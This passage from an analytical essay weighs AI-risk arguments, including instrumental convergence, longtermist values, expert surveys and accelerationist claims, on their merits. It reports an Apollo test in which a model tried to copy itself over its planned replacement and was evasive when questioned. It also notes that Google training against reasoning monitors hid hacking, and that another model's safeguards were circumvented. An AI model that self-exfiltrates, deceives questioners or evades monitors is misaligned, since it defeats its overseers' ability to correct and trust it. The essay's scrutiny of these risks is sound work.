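Lineage may still explain which observations researchers look for. Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics papers mention direct harm to society, compared with only 11% of safety papers, and that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements. Someone who read only safety research would therefore get a lopsided picture of what AI does, even if every paper were accurate.

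### Goals, resources and the off switch

The worry about AI escaping control rests largely on instrumental convergence, the argument about goals that Bostrom popularised. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A capable goal-seeking machine chooses actions that it expects to achieve its goal.
2. For most goals, a machine is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and has more resources.
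3. A machine that is capable enough to recognise this has a reason to seek those things, whatever its goal is.
4. People who try to switch the machine off, change its goal or keep resources from it are then in its way.

A toy example shows why the second step is plausible. A machine stands at a junction. If it turns left, someone switches it off, and if it turns right, it can go on to any one of three rooms. If its goal gives each of the four outcomes a random value, each is equally likely to be the best, so three goals out of four favour turning right. With 99 rooms on the right, 99 out of 100 do. The goal need not include survival for its own sake, because being switched off rules out most of the outcomes the goal might favour.

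In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result for idealised machines that always choose the best action. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing who funded it. Turner has warned against applying it directly to trained models, which don't always choose the best action and don't get their goals at random.

When TIME asked Stuart Russell about the danger of AI, he answered that "any sufficiently intelligent system will carry out actions that further its objectives". His example was a machine that fixes climate change by eliminating people. This argument does not mention posthumans, digital people or the distant future, and it would be just as strong or weak if humanity had only fifty years left.

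The same TIME article describes one of Apollo's tests of the third step. Researchers told Claude 3 Opus that its goal was to advance renewable energy and that "nothing else matters", then let it find a memo saying that the company planned to replace it. The model tried to copy itself over its replacement and was evasive when questioned. The models tested did this in 0.3% to 10% of runs, depending on the model. The test shows that a model can work out that survival serves its goal and will sometimes act on that. It shows much less about how models normally behave, because the researchers had told this one to ignore everything else.

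#### The Mechanize objection

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, have criticised this way of thinking on its merits. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection produced creatures that enjoy ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained AIs to have equally unpredictable preferences, which they think would be fatal to people once the AIs were powerful enough.

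Barnett and his co-authors think the comparison fails. Natural selection acts only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train current models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. That makes it more like upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. Children who grow up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will usually condemn it too.

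Critics also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about present models. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery as signs of alien motives, but the critics reply that people do all these things, and that millions of people use AI every day and almost never catch it plotting against them. The theory's defenders say that a model could be pretending. The critics answer that a colleague who brings cookies to the office could also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

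Their last argument is that AI will become powerful gradually. They expect AI to spend a long time in a position like Microsoft's, able to resist some attempts to control it but unable to take over the world. During that time, developers could find faults and correct them, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes.

Lineage doesn't help in judging these arguments. All three worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy largely funded, so classifying people by their donors would put them in the same group as Yudkowsky. They also have a commercial interest in AI development continuing, which is a good reason to check their arguments but has no bearing on whether gradient descent resembles evolution. They call the book's method closer to theology than science, and explain that it relies on long chains of untestable reasoning about ideal beings. They add that it would be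 unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders.

Some readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the worry. One answered that people can assess a logical argument about future machines before any data exist. Another pointed out that a machine wouldn't need alien motives to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. The second reply is good because many historical tyrants had entirely human motives, and their limits usually came from other people's power to resist.

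Google's accidental experiment supports both sides in part. The training produced what it rewarded, as the comparison with upbringing would predict. But it rewarded reasoning that didn't mention hacking, whereas Google wanted a model that didn't hack. Predictable training gives developers the behavior they want only if they can measure it. The experiment also shows a limit to learning from mistakes, because a fault is harder to correct once it no longer appears in the model's reasoning. Still, gradual correction worked here as it is supposed to, since Google found the problem in a small run outside any product, and its staff now avoid training directly against the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

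Barnett and colleagues' objection is strong against the near-certainty in the book's title, which neither evolution nor anything known about gradient descent justifies. It is weaker against someone who thinks the risk is 5%, because ruling that out would require showing that developers will notice every serious fault before a model becomes too capable to correct. Gebru and Torres have reason to doubt this, since they argue that no amount of testing can certify a fully general system as safe.

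### The value of future people

A claim's ancestry matters more when the claim rests on intuition. No experiment can determine whether losing a trillion people who might have lived is worse than losing eight billion who are alive. Philosophers test such judgements partly against their own reactions to imaginary cases. If people with similar educations and friends react the same way, their background may explain the agreement.

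In a 2019 study of 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how widely people share the longtermist reaction. They asked participants to compare a world with no catastrophe, one in which 80% of people die, and one in which everyone dies. Longtermists think the step from 80% dying to everyone dying is by far the greater loss, because extinction also removes the whole future. Most participants thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying was the greater loss. More participants agreed with the longtermists when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, or told them that the survivors would build a utopia.

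Longtermists can't treat their reaction as obvious common sense. A longtermist who acquired it among admirers of Bostrom has some reason to be less confident in it. This doesn't refute longtermism, since people may neglect the distant future until someone mentions it.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the risk and on what anyone can do about it. Suppose a $10 million project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. It would save eight lives on average, counting only the eight billion people now alive. Malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so the same money would save about 2,000 lives if spent on nets. In this case, the project is the better choice only for someone who gives great weight to future people, so the origin of that judgement is worth examining.

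If the project lowered the risk by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 present lives on average, so longtermists and their critics should both prefer it to the nets. The two options would save the same number of present lives if the reduction were one in four million. A critic using the origins of longtermism against a safety project therefore needs to ask whether the project's supporters rely on a large reduction in risk or a tiny one.

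Values also affect what people count as a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro note that AI companies' safety frameworks require action when a model could help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape control. Most of the frameworks don't require it when a model discriminates by race on a huge scale, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. A small community with similar experiences could easily overlook a danger that its members don't face, and its lineage is a fair clue to which dangers it might have missed.

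### What experts believe

Agreement among experts is worth less when they are likely to make the same mistakes. If *n* experts each estimate something, and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, then their average is about as reliable as that of this many independent experts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as nine experts whose errors are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, they provide about as much as two.

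AI safety researchers' errors are probably fairly correlated. People who find the argument about goals convincing are more likely to join the field, and people who stop believing it have a reason to leave. Those who stay often share funders, conferences and reading lists. The history that Gebru and Torres trace is useful evidence because it shows how closely connected many of these people were. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent researchers would be, though the history doesn't show that they are wrong. The same correction applies to agreement among engineers at AI companies, who share employers and hold stock options.

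A survey of researchers across all of AI avoids some of this problem. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran one in autumn 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

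Because the response rate was low, the result depends heavily on who answered. If every researcher who didn't reply would have given a chance below 10%, the true share at or above that level would be only 6–8%, though this is very unlikely. The wording also affected the answers. Other participants, who were asked about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by people failing to control AI, gave a higher median of 10%. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't exceed the total, and many respondents evidently had no settled estimate. They also answered three years ago, when AI systems were much weaker than those of 2026, and skill at building models doesn't make anyone good at forecasting.

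AI Impacts has ties to Yudkowsky's institute and to effective altruist donors. These ties are a reason to examine closely how it worded the survey questions and whom it invited, both of which it published. The answers came from a much wider group and show that worry about AI risk extended beyond the TESCREAL bundle, though they are too unstable to support any particular figure.

### Who should be trusted with power

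Some people in AI safety ask for power as well as attention. They want to build dangerous systems because they believe they would be more careful than their rivals, to test everyone else's systems, or to help write the rules. No one can check in advance how they will behave, so it is reasonable to look at the people themselves.

Even so, an idea's distant ancestry is a poor guide to whom to trust. Huxley's opinions can affect what an AI company does today only through something that exists today, such as a belief its managers still hold or a condition a donor sets, and critics can object to that directly. Present interests, by contrast, affect every decision. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants to release it, whether Bostrom or Hayek influenced its founders.

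thezvi complains that Google's report on Argon switches between predecessors when comparing models, so that Argon always comes out ahead. A marketing department would choose comparisons this way regardless of its intellectual history.

Lineage can also make people too trusting. Anthropic's founders came from circles that care intensely about alignment, so an admirer might assume that alignment comes first in the company's plans. In November 2026 Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is meant to publish some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. Anthropic may well be doing a great deal of alignment work, but without a published goal, outsiders have nothing to measure that work against.

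More useful questions concern accountability, such as who can inspect the company's evidence, who can overrule or dismiss its managers, and whether the people a mistake would hurt have any say. Silva and Oduro object that companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. That objection would be just as strong if AI ethicists had written the frameworks.

Someone's past matters when it shows what they still want. If a person who asks to control advanced AI has written that digital minds should replace humanity, the public has good reason to refuse. An essay from last year is much better evidence of what that person wants now than a mailing-list post from 1996, and asking them directly may be better still.

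### The same tests for accelerationist claims

Accelerationists can point to real observations. Barnett and colleagues note that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and OpenAI's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests suggests that the improvement has continued. Like Google's finding about hidden shortcuts, these results count as evidence no matter who likes them, but they don't show that much more capable systems will be safe.

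Their idea that a thousand good AGIs would restrain a bad one is a conceptual argument, and its weakness has nothing to do with Nick Land. Suppose that a dangerous AGI has to get past ten others, each with a 10% chance of failing to stop it. If their failures are independent, its chance of success is one in ten billion. If all ten share a flaw because developers trained them in the same way, the chance could be as high as 10%. Releasing models openly also helps people who want to do harm. According to Reuters, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular set it, and Anthropic, a competitor, got round its safeguards with fairly simple techniques. Verdon's argument from thermodynamics is flawed for a different reason, because it infers what people ought to do from what happens, and it would be just as flawed if a safety researcher had thought of it.

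Verdon's hope of spreading civilisation and consciousness through the universe is a value judgement that appeals to a small circle of technologists. If the Extropian background of Bostrom's intuitions is a reason to be less confident in them, confidence in Verdon's should fall by the same amount.

Verdon's estimate that the risk is "zero or near zero" is an expert opinion at best. His training is in quantum computing and his company makes hardware for AI, so he has limited expertise in how models behave and a financial interest in low estimates. He also helped found a movement against people who worry about AI. These are reasons to give his estimate less weight, but they don't show that the risk is high, just as effective altruist funding doesn't show that it is low.

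To judge the estimate on its merits, one can multiply three probabilities: that people build and widely deploy AI more capable than themselves, that some of it then pursues aims they would reject, and that they fail to stop it. Verdon wants such AI as soon as possible and expects it to succeed, so he should put the first probability close to one. A total risk of one in a thousand would then require the other two to be about 3% each. Justifying figures that low would take evidence that rules out both persistent hidden faults and failures of control, and the results from 2026 are too mixed to do that. "Near zero" could also mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the expected deaths among people now alive would be eight million in the first case and eight in the second.

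Accelerationists also ask to be trusted with power, though they seldom describe it that way. If governments leave AI to the market, as Andreessen wants, executives and investors like him will decide how fast it develops. Andreessen's investments, unlike Marinetti's politics, are relevant to whether to agree with him, because he stands to profit from a rule he presents as good for everyone. He would have to answer to customers and investors, but not to anyone else his products harmed.
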